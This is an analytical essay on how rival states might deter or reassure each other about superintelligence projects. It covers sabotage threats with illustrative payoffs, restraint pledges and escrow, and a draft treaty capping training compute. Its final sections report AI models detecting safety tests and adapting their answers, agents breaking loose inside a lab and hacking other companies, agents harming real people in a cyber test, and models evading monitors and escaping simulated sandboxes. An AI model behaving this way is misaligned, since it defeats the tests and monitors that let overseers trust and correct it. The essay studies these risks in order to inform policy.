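| 0% | 40 | 120 |
| 20% | 20 | 60 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

Rehman and colleagues' objection corresponds to a penalty of zero. With no penalty, a state that is sure of keeping control will race unless sabotage works every time. If sabotage works a quarter of the time, the penalty needed to deter such a state would have to be worse than losing everything it has under mutual restraint. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The more the racer itself fears losing control, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it, and at the 40 per cent threshold found earlier no penalty is needed.

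The result changes if the threatening state keeps building. The other state then risks foreign rule, an outcome worth 10, if it holds back. If sabotage works half the time, the same method gives a minimum penalty of 45(1 − *p*). Even a state that sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster needs a penalty of 22.5 to stay out of the race. A government that sabotages its rival's project while running its own therefore gives up most of the advantage that a shared fear would bring.

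Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their harshest threats for a recursion. If it ignored several warnings, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions. Safer methods would help the adviser in particular but give the minister little comfort, since a rival that gave up recursion could still win by other means.

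The scores assume that governments weigh risks and benefits rationally, but real ones may not. MIRI notes that risk-averse leaders might give up a project if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment. Fear and ambition could make the same leaders accept dangers they would normally refuse. A government might also let private companies press ahead for fear of spoiling whatever chance it had of winning. The fear of losing control is also unlikely to be strongest where it is most needed. The government running the most reckless project probably thinks the danger is small, so stopping it will depend almost entirely on the threat.

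### Would the threatened government back down?

Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims and assigns each a probability, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens. The first is that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney puts at 70 per cent, as noted earlier. The second is that China, if it expects this, takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, which is about 60 per cent likely. The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war, also about 60 per cent likely. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more.

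Delaney counts both American dominance and a takeover by an escaped American AI as disempowerment, so the estimate does not separate the two fears. But each probability could change if the United States itself feared losing control.

China might become a little more likely to expect disaster. If American officials and engineers were openly afraid of their own systems, Chinese analysts would have better grounds for taking the danger seriously. This might matter because, as Delaney notes, influential people in China are more often sceptical than their American counterparts that present methods will lead to superintelligence. But some of them might suspect that the fear was a trick to slow China down.

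It is harder to predict whether China would act. China would expect a frightened United States to give way more easily, which makes sabotage look safer. But it would also have less need of sabotage, because the United States might slow down without it. Delaney's second claim is true only if attacks delay American AI. If a threat worked so well that China never had to carry it out, the claim would be false, although this would count as success under MAIM.

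The chance that the United States would back down should rise the most. Delaney thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If the United States also doubted that it could control a superintelligence, backing down would mean giving up an advantage it was not sure it could gain.

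The government would also have a way to give up without humiliation. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents might portray a settlement as weakness and surrender to blackmail. Delaney observes that the government could instead say it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. This explanation would be easier to believe if the government had published those worries before the threat arrived, and if the sabotage had stayed covert. If missiles had hit a data centre, few voters would believe that the attack had not influenced the decision.

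A government without such worries could give the same explanation, so a rival can learn little from it about how long the restraint will last. A president who had called a halt for safety could also end it once engineers announced that they had solved the problem. Foreign threats might even weaken the domestic case for caution, since opponents could accuse scientists who warned about AI of repeating the enemy's demands.

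Invented numbers can illustrate how these changes might combine. If the fear of losing control raised the chance of backing down from 60 to 85 per cent and changed nothing else, Delaney's total would rise from 25 to about 36 per cent. If it also raised the first probability to 80 per cent but cut the second to 40, because China saw less need to attack, the total would be only 27 per cent. The total would hardly change, even though an American slowdown had become much more likely, because some of the slowdown would happen without sabotage.

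### Which criticisms survive a fear of losing control

Some objections to MAIM concern whether sabotage is physically possible. Mazarr, summarising the case he made with Rehman and Mueller, writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, on companies with lax security and on fragile supply chains. Fear of losing control does not settle this dispute. If anything, the adviser needs sabotage to achieve more than the minister does, because slowing one rival would help little if a third country or a domestic company carried on.

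MAIM could slow AI but probably not halt it for good. *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and chips would keep improving while the threat held, until nobody needed a giant data centre to go beyond today's most advanced AI. The time gained helps the minister if the threatening state catches up, but it helps the adviser only if researchers learn how to control a superintelligence before it becomes cheap to build.

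Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone could strike might use it to block the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Whoever is right about the timing, Mazarr's objection is much weaker for a government that fears losing control, because avoiding sabotage would only bring it sooner to a machine it could not control.

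The objection that red lines are vague weakens less. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it is more cautious than it would be if nobody ever fired.

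These examples concern acts that a government knows to be hostile, but a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI each month may believe it is doing nothing unusual. A rule that people must approve each new design would be easier to state than a limit on how far ahead a country may get, and both governments could apply it to themselves. They might still disagree over how much human approval was enough.

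Another dispute is about legitimacy. Wildeford and Delaney note that the world regards training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that norms can change, since Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state that says "you may not get ahead of us" will persuade few neutral countries, especially if it is trying to get ahead itself. A state has a better case if it has given up similar work at home and can say that the rival's project endangers everybody.

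Wildeford and Delaney also worry that nobody may know who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, since anonymous sabotage can still deter by making failure more likely. But they also want early, limited sabotage to serve as a warning, and a warning is of little use to a government that does not know who sent it or what they want. The problem is smaller if all likely attackers fear losing control, because they would all demand the same thing, a halt to the dangerous method. If they fear dominance, each might want something different, such as a copy of the model or a share of the profits.

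MAIM also requires governments to understand each other's fears. *Against racing to AGI* argues that leaders must already believe that rivals would sabotage them or go to war, so there is always a danger that someone "doesn't get the word". This criticism is much weaker if leaders fear their own project, because they can decide that a recursion is too dangerous without predicting what Beijing or Washington might do.

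The problem of observation is harder to avoid. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a superintelligence project that does not exist. Or it might miss a new model architecture and let China reach superintelligence first. Advances in algorithms are harder to detect than chips and data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

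Arnold adds that progress may be too fast for spies to follow or spread over many laboratories, and that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. A shared fear of losing control would help mainly with the last problem, since the two governments could openly exchange information about accidents and safeguards. It would not slow a sudden breakthrough, and it would make the number of laboratories a bigger problem, because the minister can concentrate on the few that might win, while the adviser has to watch any that might be careless.

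Uncertainty about a rival's progress could push both sides to act early. Arnold imagines each government deciding to attack first because it expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough. The RAND critique that Mazarr quotes describes the result as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause a war, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which they say would create this danger with or without MAIM. They argue that agreed warnings, inspections and limited first steps would reduce the danger.

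Their reply is fair about the cause of the danger, and the fear of losing control does not remove it. A government that believes a foreign machine may escape next week has as little time to check its intelligence reports as one that expects to be conquered. But the second fear changes the attacker's reason to strike first. The minister may want to strike before the rival does, because the loser of that exchange falls behind. The adviser thinks the home project ought to stop anyway, and so has less reason to fear being hit first.

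Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will bring a single decisive moment. He expects it to develop in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with a growing number of accidents and malicious uses that attacks on AI projects could not remedy. He would rely instead on restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. MIRI would keep the threat but set the red lines earlier, at chips and computing power. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, the minister has less reason to fear a sudden defeat. The adviser may have just as much to fear, although some accidents will come before the worst one.

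Deterrence could also make those accidents more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states in a standoff would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and could defeat an enemy's, which might encourage designers to build systems that seek power. But the standoff would also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, and the paper leaves open which effect would be larger. It suggests that states might make use of that time by cooperating, unless the threats had made them too hostile to do so. A government willing to stop still has to believe that the state threatening it will not use the pause to get ahead.

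## What could reassure a rival that fears being ruled

The leading state could also try to reassure its rival. A government that fears foreign rule might leave a superintelligence project alone if it trusted the builder's pledge not to dominate it, or if it expected to remain strong enough not to need a pledge.

Reassurance may be enough if it makes living under the rival's power better than fighting a war. Suppose a state's rival will soon complete a superintelligence and is certain to keep control of it. In the illustrative scores, being ruled by the rival is worth 10 to the state, while attacking, which stops the project but brings war, is worth 20. The state therefore attacks. If the rival could raise the value of living under its power to 30, waiting would be better.

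The state would not have to trust the pledge completely to prefer waiting to war. Suppose living beside an all-powerful rival that leaves it alone is worth 50, a little less than the 60 for mutual restraint. If the state sees an even chance that the rival will keep its word, waiting is worth 30, halfway between that 50 and the 10 it gets if the rival breaks its word. If the chance is one in four, waiting is worth 20, the same as war.

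No pledge can prevent the rival's leaders from losing control of the machine, and if they did, the state would be left with 0. If the chance of their losing control is more than one in three, waiting is worth less than 20, even if the pledge has raised the value of the rival's rule to 30. If the chance is above 60 per cent, the state would rather attack than wait, even if it were certain that the rival would keep its word.

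### Why a pledge is hard to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. One of the two obstacles it identifies is the power shift problem, which is that the balance of power will have changed by the time a pledge of restraint matters. A president who attacks another country today risks retaliation, sanctions and the loss of allies, but a president with a decisive strategic advantage might have little to fear from any of these. Even a fine that would ruin the country now might seem trivial once AI had multiplied its economy.

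The type shift problem is that the government giving the pledge may change. Game theorists use "type" for a player's hidden character, which here means how much a government wants to dominate others. An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, and existing leaders may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No current leader has ever held so much power, so their past conduct is a poor guide to how they would use it.

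Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Suppose the pledge would bind a government that stayed restrained but not one that turned aggressive. The rival should then choose not to attack only if the chance of such a change is at most *c*/*V*, where *c* is what it would lose in a war and *V* is what it would lose under foreign rule. In the illustration, a state scores 50 if its rival leaves it alone. It would lose 30 of that in a war and 40 under foreign rule, so the limit is 75 per cent. The government that believes "Better dead than Red" scores foreign rule at −50. It would still lose 30 in a war but would lose 100 under foreign rule, so its limit is only 30 per cent.

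China has its own reasons to doubt American assurances. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that it thought were challenging its core interests. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences will believe a state's actions over its words. A government racing hard to win will therefore struggle to appear harmless. Any pledge it made would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

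### Paying to be believed

Strategists call a promise that costs nothing "cheap talk", because a government will make it just as readily whether or not it intends to keep it. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification to examine four ways of making a promise costly.

A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. For example, a president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would hold it against anyone who broke the promise. A sunk cost is a cost the state pays at once and cannot recover, such as mobilising troops in a crisis. An instalment cost falls due later whatever the state does, such as the upkeep of a military base in a country it has promised to defend.

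A reducible cost is one that a state pays now but can partly recover by doing what it said it would. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight, since the shelters will reduce its losses if war comes. A state that wanted to show restraint would need to pay a cost that it could recover by keeping the peace.

The table below shows what an aggressive leader would gain from each choice once it had a decisive advantage. Without any signal, it gets 100 if it dominates its rival and 60 if it leaves the rival alone. Each signal carries a penalty of 50.

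| Signal | Leaves its rival alone | Dominates its rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 |
| Tying hands: it loses 50 if it breaks its pledge | 60 | 50 |
| Sunk cost: it has already spent 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Instalment cost: it must pay 50 later in any case | 10 | 50 |
| Reducible cost: it has paid 50 and gets it back if it keeps its pledge | 60 | 50 |

Sunk and instalment costs reduce the leader's payoffs for domination and restraint equally, so it still prefers to dominate. Tying hands and reducible costs reduce only the payoff for domination. They work here because they reduce it by 50, which is more than the 40 the leader would gain by dominating. They would fail if the reduction were less than 40.

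The rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions from a sunk cost, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a peaceful one by avoiding an attack. Suppose an attack would leave either leader with 20. A peaceful leader, which has no wish to dominate, expects 60 if nobody attacks, so it will pay up to 40 to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader expects 100, so it will pay up to 80. It can therefore copy any payment a peaceful leader would make, wait until it has superintelligence, and then dominate. Paying in instalments fails for the same reason.

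Tying hands usually reveals nothing about the leader's intentions either, because both peaceful and aggressive leaders would make the pledge. It works by giving even an aggressive leader a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest find an exception. An aggressive leader might refuse to tie its hands if it would rather fight immediately than hold an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it expected its rival to catch up. Willingness to make the pledge would then be good evidence of peaceful intentions.

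The threat of a damaged reputation is unlikely to be enough to make a state keep its promise to a rival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing to cooperate with it later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still deter a state somewhat, because a government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

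Congress could further discourage a first strike by requiring the president to consult it beforehand, though such a law would need careful wording. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours. New rules for secret AI weapons could even frighten a rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

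Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its word. If the deposit came back on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could collect it and then attack. They therefore suggest a deposit that its owner can use without taking it back. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and operate them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its pledge. This might also appeal to the adviser, since the host could switch off a misbehaving system, unless the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

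It is hard to say how large the deposit should be. AI-driven growth could make today's fortunes small by comparison, so Patell and Guest suggest prized historical artefacts, which would not become more abundant. A country with superintelligent weapons might also take its deposit back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

An automatic mechanism could replace the host. It might cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Under a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a report of a serious breach would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic switch would be much faster, but an enemy might be able to trigger it with false evidence and disarm a country that had attacked nobody.

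### Making domination impossible

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that would make domination extremely difficult or impossible, whatever the leader later wanted. One version is to build AI that cannot design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Another is to build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them for domination, even if its own government orders it to.

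A model specification, the document in which developers set out how a model should behave, could include a clause on respecting other countries' sovereignty. Delaney suggests a clause that would forbid an American AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a new AI that lacks the same rule. Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to bind itself so tightly. A clause that officials could easily remove would still signal good intentions, though only weakly. The signal would be stronger if officials had to follow a public procedure to remove the clause.

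No developer can yet make a model refuse reliably. Users often find ways to get forbidden answers, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A government that wanted to break its pledge might well have access to the weights.

The rival would also have to verify the guarantee. It would need to know that the systems it could see could not or would not help with domination, and that no others were hidden from it. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. American developers would resist close inspection if it revealed how to build better models.

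Even an AI that never helped with weapons could make discoveries that people later turned into weapons. Preventing this would mean restricting much useful science. Controls built into AI chips would have the same weakness. Engineers have proposed flexible controls that could stop a system from acquiring particular abilities, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these could take several years to develop.

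A guarantee would also have to survive when AI systems built their successors. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the guarantee, and pass on the same refusal. But engineers normally want to be able to correct mistakes in an AI's goals, and a permanent guarantee would probably take this ability away. Patell and Guest warn that this could make accidents more likely, and that people could use the same method to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. A measure meant to reassure a government that fears foreign rule could therefore increase the danger of losing control of AI.

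Active shields, which are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, could reassure a rival. The engineer Eric Drexler discussed the idea in 1987. Nuclear powers already fit their weapons with locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individuals, not the government that owns the weapons. A shield would have to detect attacks reliably, even though its owner might fake one to unlock it or an enemy might disguise one to keep it locked. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location. In either case, these restricted weapons would have to make up most of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons.

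### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not provide complete reassurance in the hardest case, where a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. But a real government would probably doubt whether AI can bring such an advantage at all, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. The danger is the product of all three probabilities, so doubts about the first two reduce the danger that a pledge has to address.

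The government that scores foreign rule at −50 will wait only if the chance of being ruled is at most 30 per cent. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American assurances have to reduce the chance that the advantage is used for domination to 30 per cent. If it instead sees a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States will gain it if so, the probability of an American advantage is 49 per cent. Assurances then need only reduce the chance that the advantage is used for domination to about 61 per cent. On the same estimates, the government that scores foreign rule at 10 would need no assurances, because its limit is 75 per cent.

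The advantage might also be temporary. A rival that expects to catch up in five years only needs a pledge to last that long, and can accept some risk that later leaders would break it.

Governments can also worsen a rival's fear by exaggerating what AI will do. Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military potential. The American government might find this advice hard to follow, since companies are heard much more on the subject and need to attract investors.

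### Keeping a balance

Unlike a pledge, a balance of power gives a state some means of protecting itself without depending on its rival's goodwill. Delaney argues that China is unlikely to lose its great-power status or its regime if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, because the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first.

But two countries trying to stay level with each other can end up racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the danger is greatest in a tight race, because each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get superintelligence first. Parity would be much safer if both countries agreed to advance slowly, but each would have to check that the other was keeping to the agreed pace.

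Rivals with equally capable AI systems might not have equal power. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that models two economic blocs, argues that economic forces can shape the rivalry even while the blocs' best AI systems are becoming more alike. Economists disagree about how long an early lead would last. A RAND report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, contrasts the view that rivals would erode the lead through imitation and investment with the view that AGI could make it permanent. The essay's model tracks incomes, not military power, so it cannot show whether the richer bloc could rule the poorer one.

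The leader could also share what AI produces. If this raised the value of living under the leader's power from 10 to 30, mutual restraint would become slightly easier. When the chance of losing control is 50 per cent, a state would need to be 64 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, down from 69 per cent. Sharing would also make defeat less frightening, which leads teams to take more precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

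The leader could help the rival by sharing medicines and income, which wouldn't give it a dangerous system, but sharing models would create another place where people might lose control of AI. Mueller adds that technology that makes a rival less suspicious may also make it better able to attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, recommends giving early access to AI's commercial benefits to countries that meet common safety and security standards. This would give a frightened rival a reason to be more careful.

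Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A yearly supply of medicines would be better than a single gift, because each side would have something to lose by breaking the agreement. But a leader might stop the supply once it no longer needed anything in return, so the power shift problem applies to benefits as well as promises.

A secure nuclear force would reassure a state even if it had little trust in the country leading in AI. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. China's progress in AI would therefore matter to American security only if the gap became large enough to threaten the homeland. Beijing could apply the same reasoning to an American lead if it trusted its own nuclear force.

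The Substack writer pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could escape nuclear deterrence within two to five years, because it could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could adapt. If so, the rival's nuclear weapons would protect it only temporarily.

States can also help keep each other's deterrents secure. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. A state that leads in AI might likewise choose not to use it to hunt submarines or build a missile shield. A rival may otherwise respond with new weapons. According to James Fearon, American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting them seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences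 cannot stop.

Secure deterrents would not speed up the AI race, and might slow it by making it less frightening to fall behind. But they would not stop an AI from escaping. New weapons built to preserve deterrence could also add to the danger if states hid them abroad or gave their command systems more freedom to fire.

### Preparing for a rival's success

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also use its new capabilities with restraint, to show that it did not intend to subjugate anyone. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the strategy includes better intelligence about the other side, continued investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and a broad effort to make society resilient to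 attacks and accidents.

Mazarr models this strategy on the Cold War. He thinks peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate, not on a constant threat to strike first. The strategy also assumes that AI progress will be gradual. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic casts some doubt on that assumption, so a rival may have less time to adjust than Mazarr expected in February.

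The strategy would not end the race, because each country would have to invest enough to keep up with the other and speed up if it fell behind. Mazarr's programme of resilience includes work on aligning and controlling AI, and stronger infrastructure could limit the damage from early accidents. But the programme would not prevent either country from building a superintelligence it could not control.

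Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy for the United States, called AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or limit how fast companies and governments advance AI. But a state confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to rush or to attack beforehand.

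Such preparations can alarm a rival. Mueller thinks most protective measures are relatively safe because they add little offensive power, but they also make it harder for a frightened rival to stop the project. The leader might instead leave its data centres exposed to reassure its rival, though Mueller points out that it could not then maximise their protection. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds another reason for concern. It finds that modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive ones, so a country that prepared only to survive might end up in front.

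Some protections would also worry anyone who fears losing control. Spare data centres and independent power supplies, which keep an AI system running through an attack, could also keep it running when its own operators try to shut it down.

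## What could reassure a rival that fears lost control

A rival that fears losing control of AI needs to know how the leader's system behaves, how engineers trained it and whether they could stop it. The rival can learn almost none of this from the leader's good intentions.

The leader could try to show that it is not building a dangerous system, which inspectors can partly check by counting chips. Or it could keep building and try to show that the system will stay under control, which is much harder.

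### Limits on computing power

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft a treaty based on counting chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty therefore limits the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, which are the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

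| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may do it |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Training a model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may do it |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

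Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cheat who wanted to finish the 10²⁴ run in a month would need about 380 chips, which a government could probably hide. Finishing a 10²⁶ run in the same time would need about 38,000 chips, worth over a billion dollars, and a much larger power supply.

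The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computing to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, since the weights of many are public, but could not retrain them on a large scale.

Better algorithms are the main thing this check would miss. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. If someone learned to build a superintelligence with 10²⁰ operations, one H100 could do it in little more than a day, and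 no inspectorate could prevent that. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges fundamental uncertainty about how much computing a dangerous system would need.

The draft therefore also bans some research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The Soviet biological weapons program gives some reason to doubt this. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, and Western governments learned the true scale only from defectors. An AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI did much of the work.

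### Inspection of data centres

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters of chips into declared facilities. It would update its register of them every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could examine training code and data on site but not take copies away. In runs above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

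Inspectors could miss chips that a country never declared and might misread what the declared ones were doing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI when checking compliance. Inspectors would begin by working out whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one. Engineers hope to build tamper-resistant mechanisms into chips to do this automatically, but the methods are immature, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first.

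The diplomatic side of inspection is much more mature. The United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But unlike a missile, a chip can change purpose between visits, because it can be switched from running a model for customers to training a new one within a day.

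### Where to draw the line

A limit on automated AI research would address the adviser's fear more directly than a limit on chips. Inspectors could examine how many AI agents a laboratory ran, what tasks they did and which decisions people still made. No agreed method exists for measuring this automation, which is already well advanced. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

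In MIRI's essay on deterrence, David Abecassis argues that a red line at automated research comes too late. A state could go from permitted uses, such as writing software, to a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal before its rival could react. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, would not help much, because a model that gets better at programming in general probably gets better at AI research too.

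Abecassis would draw the line at manufacturing advanced chips, or at concentrating computing power in data centres. Chip factories take years to build and depend on a few suppliers, so a rival could see a violation coming and stop it. However, people would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Such a line would also suit both officials, because the same chips could be used to give a rival its lead and to build a machine that escapes human control.

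The draft treaty, which Abecassis co-wrote, restricts concentrations of chips but lets factories keep producing them under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement might need little time to build a superintelligence. Such a country might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories.

They believed in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. But it assumes that governments stop before anyone has trained a model that can substantially automate AI research. Once such a model exists, they write, governments must also control how people run it, which requires more intrusive checks. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research suggests that the plan's assumption about timing is already in doubt.

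### Tests, incident reports and safety cases

If the leader will not stop, the two governments could run agreed tests on each other's models. But OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers testers expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can get the same score as a safe one.

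Timing is also a problem, because outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release, when its developer may already have used it internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that during internal use a model might start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor. Apollo, a laboratory that tests AI systems, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. This might reassure the adviser, but few governments would give a rival's experts that much access, because the experts could learn how to copy the system.

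Incident reports show what has gone wrong outside the tests. They cover only failures that a developer notices and discloses, and some disclosures in 2026 came late. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in a post that AI agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the situation was much worse than the company had first implied. All three want a halt, so they have reason to stress such failures, but the delay would trouble any government that relied on a rival's reports.

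Reporting failures publicly can also reassure a rival. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in August that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work. A rival could learn from this how the institute responds to failure. The White House, however, decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so a rival could learn little from it.

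A safety case would bring such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Two governments could agree in advance what the argument had to prove and let experts from both sides look for gaps. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the science is not ready for this. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. AI companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them. The companies also don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

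### How far anyone can show control in 2026

Faisal quotes a letter dated 29 November in which AISI's leaders told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They added that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems.

Developers therefore rely on catching bad behaviour before it does harm. They commonly use one AI to monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well this could work in the models AISI tested before release. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

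AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning as a source of evidence.

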